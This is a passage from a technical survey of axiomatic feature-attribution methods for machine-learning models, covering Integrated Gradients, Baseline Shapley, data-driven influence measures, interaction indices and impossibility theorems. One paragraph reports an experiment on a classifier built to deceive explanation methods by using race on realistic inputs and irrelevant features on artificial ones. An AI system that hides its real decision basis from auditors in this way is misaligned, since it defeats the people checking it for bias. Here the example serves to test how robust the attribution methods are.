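Lundstrom and colleagues also correct the claim that efficiency implies Sensitivity(a), which is true for monotone paths but not in general. Along the same three legs, the function x₁(1 − x₂) rises from 0 to 1 only during the last leg, so feature 2 gets all the credit even though only feature 1 differs between the input and the baseline.

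Khmelnitskaya's work allows orders to have negative weights, and paths that turn back have the same effect. A path method reproduces her example (−4, 6, 6) if its path goes forward along the order 1, 2, 3, then back along 2, 3, 1, then forward along 1, 3, 2.

Lundstrom and colleagues conjectured that the original axioms characterise averages of path methods whose paths have bounded length, whether monotone or not. The conjecture is false if the method only has to cover smooth models. Take Integrated Gradients for two features, add the mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ at the input to the first attribution, and subtract it from the second. The two changes cancel in the sum, and the mixed derivative is 0 if the model ignores either feature, so efficiency, linearity and dummy still hold. But under an average of path methods, a feature's attribution can't exceed the maximum path length times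 the model's steepest slope. The function sin(kx₁)sin(kx₂)/k has slopes of at most 1, while its mixed derivative at (1, 1) is k whenever k is a multiple of 2π, so the modified method exceeds any such bound when k is large enough. The example doesn't settle the question for methods that must also cover ReLU networks, which may have no second derivative at the input.

### The repaired theorem

The repair restores Friedman's condition as *non-decreasing positivity*, a form that suits neural networks. The axiom resembles positivity for games and requires that no attribution be negative if the output never falls along any monotone path from the baseline to the input. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that, for models with continuous derivatives, a method satisfies efficiency, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity if and only if it is an average of monotone path methods. The weights on the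 paths can depend on the baseline and the input but not on the model.

Their proof reduces each attribution problem to cost sharing, much as the proof for Baseline Shapley does, but then applies Friedman's theorem. Non-decreasing positivity ensures that only the model's behaviour between the baseline and the input matters. If f and g agree there, neither f − g nor g − f falls, so the attributions for f − g are zero. We add the multiples cᵢxᵢ to stop the model from falling, and we can subtract them again by linearity because, by dummy and efficiency, they add exactly cᵢxᵢ to feature i's attribution, as they do under every path method.

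The straight line, a fixed order of features and the average over all orders all belong to this family. The theorem therefore explains why the standard axioms don't rule out any of (⅓, ⅔), (0, 1) and (½, ½) in the first example.

Non-decreasing positivity is not always desirable. One extension of Integrated Gradients attributes the output to neurons inside the network. A neuron's activation can rise and then fall while the input moves along a straight line, so the path the neurons follow can turn back. Lundstrom and colleagues take this as a sign that such paths are useful.

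### Why symmetry is not enough

The symmetry axiom applies to two features only if they have the same role in the model, the same value in the input and the same value in the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that any path other than the straight line gives some symmetric pair unequal attributions.

Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, found that the proof uses a function whose definition gives two conflicting values when one feature is low and the other high. More importantly, they found that the axiom doesn't apply to features with different values, so a method can use the straight line when the values match and a curve when they don't, and still satisfy it.

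*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) gives a simple example. Feature i follows the path x′ᵢ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)·tᵖ, where p = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)². Two features that change by the same amount move together, so symmetry holds. But for the function x₁x₂ at (1, ½) with baseline (0, 0), this method gives attributions of (0.4, 0.1), whereas Integrated Gradients gives (0.25, 0.25). Lerma and Lucas had proposed a different curve. They describe it as monotone, but between (0, 0) and (1, 3) its first coordinate is 4t² − 3t, which falls below 0 before rising to 1.

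Guided Integrated Gradients, a variant that adapts its path to the model to reduce noise, uses such a curve in practice. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) shows that this variant keeps symmetry as long as symmetric features have equal values all along the path. Linearity can fail because the path depends on the model.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repair the symmetry argument by adding affine scale invariance, which requires attributions to stay the same under a change of units. Among methods that use a single monotone path, only Integrated Gradients satisfies both axioms. The proof starts with a baseline of all 0s and an input of all 1s. Suppose that feature i is larger than feature j between a point on the path where both equal a and a later point where both equal b. The product xᵢxⱼ, clipped to the range [a², b²], changes only between these points, by b² − a² in total. Feature i's attribution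 is ∫ xⱼ dxᵢ over this part of the path. Since xⱼ is smaller than xᵢ there, this is less than ∫ xᵢ dxᵢ, which is (b² − a²)/2. Feature i therefore gets less than half of the total, although the two features are symmetric. Symmetry thus requires all features to stay equal along the path, which makes it a straight line. Affine scale invariance then extends the result to every other baseline and input.

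The weak point is the restriction to a single path. Baseline Shapley also satisfies symmetry and affine scale invariance, but it averages over n! paths for n features. The practical case for a single path is strong, since Integrated Gradients usually needs only 20 to 300 gradient calculations, whereas an image of 100 × 100 pixels has 10,000! paths to average over. However, needing less computation doesn't make an attribution more accurate.

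### Three characterisations that don't assume a path

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give three more characterisations, each built around a different axiom.

*Proportionality* requires that if a model depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is 0, each feature's attribution is proportional to its value. Suppose a model cubes an applicant's total income, made up of 1 unit of salary and 2 units of rental income. The output is 27, so the attributions must be (9, 18). Baseline Shapley gives (10, 17). Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that the axiom seems more natural for sharing costs than for explaining models. It makes sense when the features are amounts of the same thing, such as money, but much less sense for pixels or for age and income.

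*Symmetric monotonicity* compares attributions per unit, meaning a feature's attribution divided by the amount the feature changed. If model f is never steeper in feature i than model g is in feature j, then feature i's attribution per unit in f must be no larger than feature j's in g. A feature that keeps its baseline value gets an attribution of 0. Young's strong monotonicity is weaker because it compares a player only with itself across games. There is little reason to accept symmetric monotonicity if one sees no common measure for different features, such as a year of age and a dollar of income.

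The last characterisation prescribes the attributions for *monomials*, which are products of powers of features. With a baseline of 0, it requires a method to divide a monomial's value among the features in proportion to their exponents. At (2, 2), the monomial x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ has the value 2¹⁰¹, and feature 1 gets 100/101 of it. Baseline Shapley gives each feature half. A *continuity* axiom extends the rule to other smooth models by requiring that the attributions for a model's Taylor approximations, which are sums of monomials, converge to those for the model. This characterisation explains the least, because it assumes the attributions for every monomial.

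| Axioms that characterise Integrated Gradients | Which one Baseline Shapley violates |
|---|---|
| Efficiency, linearity, dummy, non-decreasing positivity, symmetry, affine scale invariance, a single path | a single path |
| Efficiency, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality | proportionality |
| Efficiency, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity | symmetric monotonicity |
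| Linearity, the rule for monomials, continuity | the rule for monomials |

The published theorem for the last row omits linearity, although the paper's summary table includes it. Linearity is necessary because, without it, a method could double the Integrated Gradients attributions for every model that is not a single monomial and still satisfy the other two axioms.

### A proof from symmetric monotonicity

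The proof for the third row relies on one consequence of symmetric monotonicity. If ∂f/∂xᵢ and ∂g/∂xⱼ are the same function, each is at most as large as the other, so the two attributions per unit are equal.

This is enough to determine the attributions for f = x₁x₂² at (1, 1). The derivative of f in feature 1 is x₂², which is also the derivative of x₂³/3 in feature 2. Dummy and efficiency give feature 2 the whole value of x₂³/3, which is ⅓. Feature 1 must therefore get ⅓ in f, and efficiency gives feature 2 the remaining ⅔. Baseline Shapley violates the axiom here because it gives feature 1 ½.

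The general proof repeats this step. We can take the baseline to be 0 and ignore features that keep their baseline values.

1. If a monomial contains only one feature, dummy and efficiency give that feature the whole value.
2. Otherwise, choose one feature, say the last, and call it n. For any other feature i in the monomial, lower the exponent of i by one, raise the exponent of n by one, and multiply by mᵢ/(mₙ + 1), where mᵢ and mₙ are the original exponents. The derivative of this new term in feature n equals the derivative of the original monomial in feature i, so the two attributions per unit are equal.
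3. The new term has fewer factors other than xₙ. Repeating the step eventually leads to a power of xₙ alone, which step 1 covers. Working back from there, we find the attribution of every feature except n, and efficiency gives the attribution of n. Each feature's fraction of the total is its exponent divided by the sum of the exponents, which is what Integrated Gradients gives.
4. By linearity, the method equals Integrated Gradients for every polynomial.
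5. For any other smooth model f, choose a polynomial P whose derivative in feature i differs from that of f by less than a small number ε. The derivative of f then lies between those of P − εxᵢ and P + εxᵢ. By symmetric monotonicity, the attribution of feature i in f lies between its attributions in these two polynomials. As ε shrinks, both converge to the Integrated Gradients value for f.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn adapted this argument from a proof that Young published in 1985 for cost sharing.

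### Networks with kinks

The last proof assumes smooth models, but ReLU has no derivative at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues believed that efficiency holds for any continuous function that is differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas point out that Cantor's staircase is a counterexample. It climbs continuously from 0 to 1 although its slope is 0 almost everywhere, so Integrated Gradients would give 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas prove efficiency for models that have bounded slopes, as common networks do, and are differentiable at almost every point *of the path*.

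The second condition can fail even for simple networks. The function max(x₁, x₂) has a kink wherever x₁ = x₂, so its partial derivatives don't exist anywhere on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Software usually sets the slope of ReLU at 0 to 0, which hides the problem. If the network computes the maximum as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, the attributions are (0, 1). If it computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁ instead, they are (1, 0). These attributions violate both symmetry and implementation invariance, the axioms used to justify the method.

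The first two characterisations in the table also hold for networks made of smooth layers, ReLUs and maximums, wherever Integrated Gradients is defined. For the second, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn approximate the network's slope in a feature from below with smooth functions. The network minus such an approximation never falls as the feature moves towards its final value, so non-decreasing positivity gives a lower bound on the attribution. Approximating from above gives an upper bound, and the two bounds meet at the Integrated Gradients value. The third characterisation extends in the same way if we add non-decreasing positivity. Alternatively, we can state symmetric monotonicity in terms of the slopes of very small steps, which exist even at a kink.

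They also consider replacing each ReLU with *softplus*, the smooth function ln(1 + e^(αz))/α, which approaches ReLU as α grows. They show that the attributions for the smoothed network then converge to those for the original, provided that almost all of the path avoids the kinks. This condition fails for max(x₁, x₂), but the smoothed versions of both formulas give (½, ½) for every α, which is a sensible value to use there.

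Kinks can also make the attributions unstable, so that a tiny change in the input causes a large jump in the attributions. Lundstrom and colleagues show this with the function |x₁ − x₂| and baseline (0, 0). Feature 1 gets −1 at the input (1, 1.001) and +1 at (1, 0.999), although the inputs are almost identical and the output is 0.001 for both. They also prove that such jumps can't happen if the model's slopes change only gradually.

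### What Integrated Gradients gives up

Affine scale invariance covers only changes of units that stretch or shift a feature. Suppose a model predicts the flow through a square pipe as the water's speed times the square of the pipe's width, with speed 1 and width 1. This is the function x₁x₂² again, so Integrated Gradients gives ⅓ to speed and ⅔ to width. If the second feature is instead the pipe's area, which carries the same information, the flow is speed times area and each feature gets ½. Baseline Shapley gives (½, ½) either way, because it uses only the baseline and actual values of each feature.

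Integrated Gradients has another drawback on the function min(x₁, x₂). At (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), it gives (1, 0), because the first feature is the smaller one along the whole path. Baseline Shapley gives (½, ½), and Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer. If the first feature rises from 1 to 4, the output rises from 1 to 3, but the Integrated Gradients attribution changes to (0, 3). The feature that caused the rise loses all its credit, which violates demand monotonicity. Under Baseline Shapley, the first feature's share rises from ½ to 1½.

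Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that any attribution method is best for every purpose, and their theorem supports this. They prove that Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies efficiency, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance and proportionality. Integrated Gradients violates demand monotonicity, so no method satisfies all six axioms, and anyone who accepts the first four must choose between proportionality and demand monotonicity.

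## What other measures appear when a standard axiom is replaced?

The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients both assume that an explainer can run the model on any input, that it scores single features, and that the scores add up to a change in the output. Researchers have dropped each of these assumptions. Some of the standard axioms then contradict each other or stop making sense, and their replacements lead to different measures.

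### Counting changes in a dataset

An auditor may have only a list of past applicants and the decisions about them. Datta, Datta and colleagues (2015), in *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory*, study measures that take such a dataset and return one number per feature for its influence on the decisions as a whole. They begin with three axioms adapted from game theory:

- Symmetry: renaming the features, or the values of a feature, does not affect the scores.
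- Dummy: a feature gets 0 if cases that differ only in that feature always have the same output.
- Additivity: if the outputs in one dataset are the sums of those in two others with the same cases, so are the scores.

Only the measure that always gives every feature 0 satisfies all three. Suppose a dataset lists all eight possible applicants to the bank, and only the one with a high income, no bankruptcy and a guarantor gets a loan. Let s be the score of income. If only the otherwise identical applicant with a low income gets the loan, the dataset is the same except that "high" and "low" are swapped, so income again scores s. Adding the two datasets gives one in which both applicants get the loan. Income now makes no difference, so its score must be 0. By additivity its score is also 2s, so s is 0. The same argument works for every feature and every single-loan dataset, and every set of decisions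 is a sum of such datasets.

Shapley's theorem avoids this problem because its symmetry axiom lets us swap two players but not a player's presence and absence.

Datta and colleagues state the result for all datasets, but their proof works only if the dataset contains every combination of feature values. Suppose a dataset contains three of the four combinations of two yes/no features. One of these, the middle case, differs from each of the other two in a single feature. A measure could score each feature by taking the output of the case that differs from the middle case in that feature and subtracting the output of the middle case. In all other datasets, it could give every feature a score of 0. This measure satisfies all three axioms and is not always 0.

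For yes/no decisions, such as whether to accept an applicant, Datta and colleagues replace additivity with *disjoint union*. If we split the refused applicants into two groups and compare each group with all the accepted applicants, the two scores must add up to the score for the whole dataset. The same must hold if we split the accepted applicants instead.

This axiom lets us divide any dataset into pairs of one accepted and one refused applicant. If the two differ in anything besides income, the pair contains no cases that differ only in income, so income gets 0. If they differ only in income, symmetry gives income the same score in every such pair. The influence of a feature is therefore a constant times the number of pairs that differ only in that feature and have different decisions. In symbols, the measure is

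χᵢ = Σ_{a ∈ B} Σ_b |v(a with feature i set to b) − v(a)|,

where B is the dataset, v is the decision written as 0 or 1, and b runs over the values for which the changed case is also in B. The formula counts each pair twice.

For the bank's eight applicants, χ is 2 for income, 6 for bankruptcy and 2 for the guarantor. For the earlier sample of four applicants, χ is 2 for every feature, because the sample contains only one of the three pairs in which bankruptcy matters. With complete data on yes/no features that each push the decision in only one direction, χ is proportional to the size of the Banzhaf value.

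χ ranks the features of a linear classifier by the size of their weights, but increasing a weight can lower a feature's influence. Suppose a single feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model accepts when wx ≥ q. The influence is 2(q/w)(1 − q/w), which is highest when w = 2q and half of the cases pass. Beyond that point a larger weight lets nearly everyone pass, so changing the feature matters less.

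Datta and colleagues tested the approach on Google's advertising system. They set the gender, age and language of 1,200 simulated users and collected 32,451 advertisements. Among the 55 advertisements shown more than 100 times, the highest influence was 0.167, for language on a Spanish-language advertisement that only users with Spanish settings saw. The average influence of language was 0.033. The test shows that the measure can find an obvious dependence, but the experimenters chose users to cover every combination of settings, whereas in most real datasets few cases differ in exactly one feature.

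### Influence from labelled data alone

Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick (2017), in *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification*, remove the need for such pairs by comparing a case with every other case in the data. Their measures explain one case x and never query the model. A positive score for a feature means that increasing it makes x's current label more likely. The features are numbers, and there are two labels. The six axioms are:

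| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Shift invariance | Adding the same amounts to every case leaves the scores unchanged. |
| Rotation and reflection | Rotating or reflecting the data rotates or reflects the vector of scores. |
| Continuity | Small changes in the data cause only small changes in the scores. |
| Flip invariance | Swapping the two labels throughout leaves the scores unchanged. |
| Monotonicity | A new case with a higher value of a feature than x does not lower that feature's score if it has x's label, and does not raise it otherwise. |
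| Non-bias | If the labels of all other cases are random, every feature's expected score is 0. |

Monotonicity is the central axiom. If someone argues that a bank refused an applicant because of old age, finding older applicants who were also refused should not weaken the argument, and finding older applicants who got loans should not strengthen it.

According to Sliwinski and colleagues, the six axioms hold exactly for the *monotone influence measures*:

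φ(x) = Σ_{y ≠ x} ± α(‖y − x‖) · (y − x)

The sign is plus if y has the same label as x and minus if not. The function α gives each case a non-negative weight that depends only on its distance from x. Suppose a bank refused x a loan, and the weight is one over the squared distance. One applicant earned 2 units more than x and got the loan, which contributes −½ to income. Another had saved 1 unit less than x and was refused, which contributes −1 to savings. Both scores are negative because more income or savings would make a refusal less likely.

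The proof adds cases one at a time. A dataset containing only x is unchanged by any rotation about x, so all scores are 0. Adding a case y can change the vector of scores only along the line from x to y, since otherwise we could rotate the data until the change violated monotonicity. If we add both y and z, the resulting vector must lie on one line parallel to y − x and another parallel to z − x. These lines usually meet in a single point, which is the sum of the two separate contributions. If they coincide, continuity gives the same result.

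The theorem needs two corrections. First, with only one feature, all the lines coincide, so the argument fails. Other measures, such as the cube of the score, then also satisfy the axioms. Second, not every weight function satisfies continuity, because the product of distance and weight must approach 0 as y approaches x. The weight Sliwinski and colleagues used in their experiments, one over the squared distance, fails this condition and gives near-duplicates of x arbitrarily large contributions.

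The rotation axiom is also hard to accept for many datasets. Rotating a table of ages and incomes produces features that mix years and dollars. The measures do not satisfy affine scale invariance either, because measuring age in months instead of years changes all the distances and therefore the relative weights of the cases. The rotation axiom is more reasonable for pixels, which share a scale.

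One experiment used 12,156 images of happy and sad faces, each with 2,304 pixels. No two images differed in exactly one pixel, so χ was 0 for every pixel. For one happy face, the monotone measure gave high scores to a bright mouth with dark corners, and changing the image in the direction of the scores seemed to widen the smile. For a tilted face, neither this measure nor the two it was compared with gave a meaningful explanation, probably because the dataset contained few similar images.

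The other experiment used 398,684 records from a Chicago police list that scores people's risk of being involved in a shooting. The algorithm behind the list did not use race or the year of a person's last contact with the police. But for one person with a risk score of 346, these two features had influences of 38.6 and 45.3. Of the eight features the algorithm did use, only age had a larger influence in magnitude, at −66.4. Sliwinski and colleagues attribute race's influence to its correlation with the inputs, and acknowledge that determining whether an algorithm uses race requires access to the algorithm. A measure computed only from data can't distinguish between using a feature and using something correlated with it.

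### Turning sufficient reasons into scores

Minimal sufficient reasons don't have this weakness, because they depend on the model's behaviour on every input. Their drawback is that one decision can have many of them. Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, therefore turn the whole set of minimal reasons into one score per feature. They define three indices:

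- *Holler–Packel*: the number of minimal reasons that contain the feature.
- *Deegan–Packel*: the same count, but with each reason weighted by one over its size.
- *Responsibility*: one over the size of the smallest reason that contains the feature, or 0 if none does.

In their example, a lender refuses an applicant for three minimal reasons: {age, credit}, {age, bank balance} and {bank balance, credit, purpose}. The last column of the table adds Létoffé and colleagues' score, the Shapley value computed from the sets of features that guarantee the decision.

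| Feature | Holler–Packel | Deegan–Packel | Responsibility | Shapley value of sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 2 | 1 | ½ | 5/12 |
| Bank balance | 2 | 5/6 | ½ | 1/4 |
| Credit | 2 | 5/6 | ½ | 1/4 |
| Purpose | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| Sum | 7 | 3 | 11/6 | 1 |

Age and bank balance each appear in two reasons, but both of age's reasons are short, so age ranks above bank balance only in the second and fourth columns. The Holler–Packel index does not depend on how long the reasons are. If the reasons were {age, purpose}, {credit} and {bank balance}, it would be 1 for every feature, although credit alone guarantees the decision and age alone does not.

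All three indices satisfy symmetry and give 0 to a feature that appears in no minimal reason. Deegan–Packel and Holler–Packel also satisfy *minimal monotonicity*, which says that if every minimal reason containing a feature in one problem is also a minimal reason in another, the feature's score in the second problem is at least as large. Deegan–Packel scores must add up to the number of reasons, as if one point were divided among the features in each reason, while Holler–Packel scores must add up to the combined length of the reasons. The Holler–Packel requirement is harder to justify independently, since the combined length is just the sum of the Holler–Packel scores.

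Exactly one index satisfies each of these two sets of axioms. The proof resembles Young's proof for the Shapley value and uses induction on the number of reasons. If there is one reason, symmetry and the required total determine the scores. If there are several, and a feature is missing from at least one of them, we can delete the reasons that don't contain it without changing its score, which the smaller case already determines. The features that belong to every reason have the same role, so they divide the rest of the total equally.

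The Responsibility index needs different axioms. A feature's score can depend only on the size of its smallest reason, and a smaller reason can't give a lower score. A feature that is a sufficient reason on its own gets 1. Under the last axiom, *contraction*, merging several features into one can't give a score higher than the sum of their separate scores. The merged score must equal that sum if the features form a reason and none of them belongs to a shorter one. For example, merging the two members of {age, credit} gives a feature that is sufficient alone, so it gets 1. By symmetry, age and credit must each have had ½.

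Biradar and colleagues prove that no index can satisfy symmetry, minimal monotonicity and the rule for absent features if the scores must always add up to 1. If {1, 2} is the only reason, features 1 and 2 each get ½. Adding the reason {3, 4} can't change these scores, and the same argument gives features 3 and 4 ½ each, so the total is 2.

They also say that the Shapley value can't serve as an index of this kind because it needs sets other than the minimal reasons. But the other sufficient sets are just the sets that contain a minimal reason, so the scores in the table's last column can be computed from the three listed reasons alone. These scores always add up to 1, and the axiom they violate is minimal monotonicity. In the example with {3, 4}, adding the second reason lowers the scores of features 1 and 2 from ½ to ¼. The choice between these measures depends on whether discovering another,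 separate reason should make a feature less important. It should if the scores represent shares of responsibility, but not if they describe how the feature itself can guarantee the decision.

Biradar and colleagues tested the indices on a model built to deceive explanation methods. The model predicted defendants' risk from race alone when an input looked realistic, and from two irrelevant features when it looked artificial. Many of the inputs that SHAP generates look artificial. SHAP ranked race first in 42% of cases, compared with 87% for Holler–Packel and Deegan–Packel and 95% for Responsibility. However, the Responsibility index often gives features equal scores, and it also ranked each irrelevant feature first or joint first in about 61% of cases.

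### Credit for groups of features

Some effects come from a combination of features. In a film review saying that fans "won't be disappointed", neither "won't" nor "disappointed" conveys the praise alone. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) reports that an interaction in this sentence accounted for 0.778 of the total change in a model's output.

An *interaction index* gives scores to single features and to groups of up to k features. For a pair i and j, the basic quantity is

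v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T),

the amount by which the presence of j changes the contribution of i when the features in T are already present. Linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency all extend naturally to groups, but together they no longer determine a unique index. Three well-known indices keep linearity, symmetry and dummy but differ in what they add, as the definitions in *SHAP-IQ* (2023) show:

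| Index | Efficiency | Additional requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | no | Recursion: the score of a pair is i's share when j is always present minus i's share when j is absent. Larger groups follow the same pattern, and single features get their Shapley values. |
| Shapley–Taylor | yes | Interaction distribution: if only the complete set T produces any value, smaller groups inside T get 0 unless they have the maximum size k. |
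| Faith-Shap | yes | Faithfulness: the scores of the groups inside a coalition, added up, approximate its worth as closely as possible under some weighting of the coalitions. |

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) introduced the third index in *Faith-Shap*. They measure closeness by the weighted sum of squared errors. Efficiency requires an exact fit for the empty and full coalitions, and the other axioms then fix the remaining weights. If k = 1, the result is the ordinary Shapley value.

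For the earlier model f = 2x₁ + 6x₁x₂x₃, with input (1, 1, 1), baseline (0, 0, 0) and groups of at most two features, the three indices give:

| Index | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Each of the three pairs | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 17 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Faith-Shap | 1 | −1 | −1 | 3 | 8 |

The Shapley interaction index fails efficiency because its values for single features already sum to the whole output of 8, and its values for pairs add another 9. Shapley–Taylor gives feature 1 its separate effect of 2 and divides the three-way effect of 6 equally among the pairs.

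Faith-Shap gives features 2 and 3 negative scores, although neither ever lowers the output. The negative scores compensate for pair scores that are too high. Faith-Shap's sums are wrong by 1 for each single feature and each pair, which gives a total squared error of 6. Shapley–Taylor's sums are exact for single features but wrong by 2 for each pair, which gives a total of 12. Faith-Shap is therefore better for predicting what happens when features are removed, but a reader who looks at its scores individually could wrongly conclude that feature 2 lowers the output.

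Tsai and colleagues illustrate the weakness of Shapley–Taylor with 11 people doing a job that requires at least two of them. Each person adds 1 to the output, but every pair loses p through poor cooperation. With p = 0.1, Faith-Shap gives each person about 0.95 and each pair about −0.09, close to the 1 and −0.1 used to build the example. Shapley–Taylor gives each person 0, because one person alone achieves nothing, and each pair +0.1, so working together appears to help. With p = 0.2, the group's total output is 0, and so is every Shapley–Taylor score.

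Dhamdhere and colleagues prefer a different test, a model that outputs 1 when at least two of three features are present. Shapley–Taylor gives each pair ⅓ and each single feature 0, which matches the idea that only pairs matter in this model. They object that the Shapley interaction index gives every pair 0. Faith-Shap also gives every pair 0, and it gives each single feature ⅓. Both tests rely on intuitions about the right answer, and these favour different indices.

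### An axiom about computing cost

The Shapley value of n features depends on the worth of all 2ⁿ coalitions, so in practice people usually estimate it. Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues (2026), in *ESENSC*, instead make low cost an axiom. Their rule, ESENSC, looks only at the two ends of the process of adding features. It gives each feature the average of its contribution to the empty coalition and its contribution when it joins last:

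bᵢ = ½ [v({i}) − v(∅) + v(N) − v(N∖{i})]

A feature is *active* if at least one of these two contributions is not 0. ESENSC gives inactive features 0. If the b's don't add up to v(N) − v(∅), it divides the difference R equally among the active features. ESENSC requires 2n + 2 coalition worths, which for 20 features is 42 instead of 1,048,576.

Hiraki and colleagues prove that, unless there are exactly three features, ESENSC is the only rule that satisfies five axioms on the games with at least one active feature:

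1. Efficiency.
2. Dummy.
3. *Restricted differential marginality*: if the difference between what two features would add to each coalition is the same in two games, so is the difference between their shares. This applies only if both features are active and the two games have the same active features.
4. *Pairwise interaction splitting*: if the game has no interactions among three or more features, each feature gets its own effect plus half of each pair effect that involves it.
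5. *Information parsimony*: at most 2n + 2 coalition worths can affect the shares.

The Shapley value satisfies the first four axioms. The proof shows that these four already make 2n + 2 worths matter, namely those of the empty coalition, the single features, the coalitions that lack one feature, and the full coalition. By parsimony, no other worth can matter, so we can change the other worths freely. For an inactive feature, we change them until the feature never adds anything, so by dummy it gets 0. If the b's add up to the total, we change the other worths until only pair interactions remain, and the fourth axiom gives each feature its b. Otherwise, we subtract R from the worth of the full coalition and of each coalition that lacks one feature. This leaves the b's unchanged, and they now add up to the new total. By the third axiom, the shares of the active features in the original game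 must then all differ from their b's by the same amount, which efficiency fixes.

Hiraki and colleagues give five other rules, one for each axiom, to prove that the axioms are independent for four or more features. For the model f = 120x₁x₂x₃ + 20x₄, which ignores a fifth feature, with every input feature equal to 1 and a baseline of zeros, the b's are (60, 60, 60, 20, 0). They add up to 200 and the output is 140, so R = 140 − 200 = −60.

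| Rule | Shares in the example | Axiom it violates |
|---|---|---|
| ESENSC | (45, 45, 45, 5, 0) | none |
| Give each feature its b | (60, 60, 60, 20, 0) | efficiency |
| Divide R equally among all features | (48, 48, 48, 8, −12) | dummy |
| Divide R among active features in proportion to their numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 | (54, 48, 42, −4, 0) | restricted differential marginality |
| Divide the total equally among active features | (35, 35, 35, 35, 0) | pairwise interaction splitting |
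| Shapley value | (40, 40, 40, 20, 0) | information parsimony |

The sum of 200 violates efficiency, and the −12 for the unused feature violates dummy. The rule that uses the features' numbers violates the third axiom. In both the example and the model x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄, which has the same active features, features 1 and 2 each add the same amount to any coalition that contains neither. The rule gives them equal shares in the simpler model, where R = 0, but shares that differ by 6 in the example. Equal division violates the fourth axiom in the model 10x₁ + 20x₄. This model has no interactions, so the shares of features 1 and 4 must be 10 and 20, but equal division gives 15 each. The Shapley value violates only the fifth axiom, since with five features it depends on 32 worths and the limit is 12.

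The example also shows a drawback of this saving. Feature 4 adds exactly 20 to every coalition, but ESENSC gives it only 5 because it subtracts part of the excess from the other three features' interaction. ESENSC therefore violates strong dummy, which the Shapley value satisfies. It can also violate positivity. Hiraki and colleagues give a game in which adding a feature never lowers the output, yet one feature gets −0.05.

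The rule is undefined when every feature is inactive. This happens for a model that outputs 1 when at least two of four features are present, since no feature changes the output when added first or last. Hiraki and colleagues prove that with four or more features, no rule satisfies all five axioms for all games. With three features, the limit of 2n + 2 equals 2ⁿ, so parsimony excludes nothing and the Shapley value also satisfies all five axioms.

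ESENSC equals the Shapley value whenever there are no interactions among three or more features. In tests on house-price and credit-risk data with up to 16 features, it was close to exact SHAP values, and generally closer than common approximations were. In the house-price tests, every feature beyond the original eight was random noise, which a well-trained model should largely ignore, so those tests provide little evidence about how ESENSC performs on models in which many features interact.

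## What can no attribution method do?

People usually read attributions to learn how the model would respond if a feature changed, or which feature matters most, and rarely just to see how a total breaks down. Four theorems show that attributions cannot always provide this information. In two of them, the main obstacle is efficiency, the requirement that attributions add up to the change in output.

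### Efficiency against local behaviour

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Its inputs fall into regions, and within each region the output is w·x + b, where w contains one weight per feature and b is a constant. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, call an attribution method *weakly dependent* on the input if its scores depend only on the region's w and b, so they are the same throughout the region. This is a natural requirement, because the model responds to small changes in the same way everywhere in the region. The gradient meets it because it equals w.

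No efficient method does. If the scores stay the same throughout a region, so does their sum, but the output varies within the region unless every weight is 0. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the problem with a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. The network x₁ + 3x₂ + 2ReLU(x₁ − 1) − 2ReLU(x₂ − 1) has these values. With baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives:

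| Input | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

At all three inputs, raising feature 1 has three times the effect of raising feature 2, but feature 1 gets the higher score only at (4, 4). The attributions also include the stretch from 0 to 1, where feature 2 has the larger effect. Baseline Shapley gives the same numbers, because the features don't interact.

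The theorem of Srinivas and Fleuret covers more than efficiency, because their completeness axiom requires only that the output, or the change in output if there is a baseline, can be calculated from the scores and the input. The gradient satisfies this axiom for a linear model without a constant, since the output is w·x. In general, however, a linear piece with D features has D + 1 parameters, and a method has only D scores to describe them. Two different linear functions must therefore share the same scores, and no calculation can recover both outputs. The exceptions are networks without constants (biases) and cases in which the input and the baseline lie on the same linear piece.

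This counting argument needs an assumption that the published proof omits. Otherwise, a method could encode every parameter by interleaving the digits of two of them in one score, although the result would be unreadable. Requiring the scores to vary continuously with w and b excludes such methods, because every continuous function from D + 1 dimensions to D maps at least two different points to the same output.

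Srinivas and Fleuret avoid this problem by scoring the biases as well as the features. In a ReLU network, the output equals the sum of each feature's value times its gradient and each bias times its gradient. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has gradient 0 at x = 2, so their method gives x a score of 0 and the outer bias a score of 1. The full-gradient, as this representation is called, satisfies both properties but adds a score for every bias in the network. It also violates implementation invariance, because ReLU(x) and ReLU(ReLU(x) + 1) − 1 are the same function but only the second has biases to score.

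### Guessing a model's behaviour from its attributions

The reliance on a distant baseline has worse consequences. Suppose a credit score depends on income, the baseline income is 0 and an applicant's income is 2. Three models have the following outputs, with straight lines in between:

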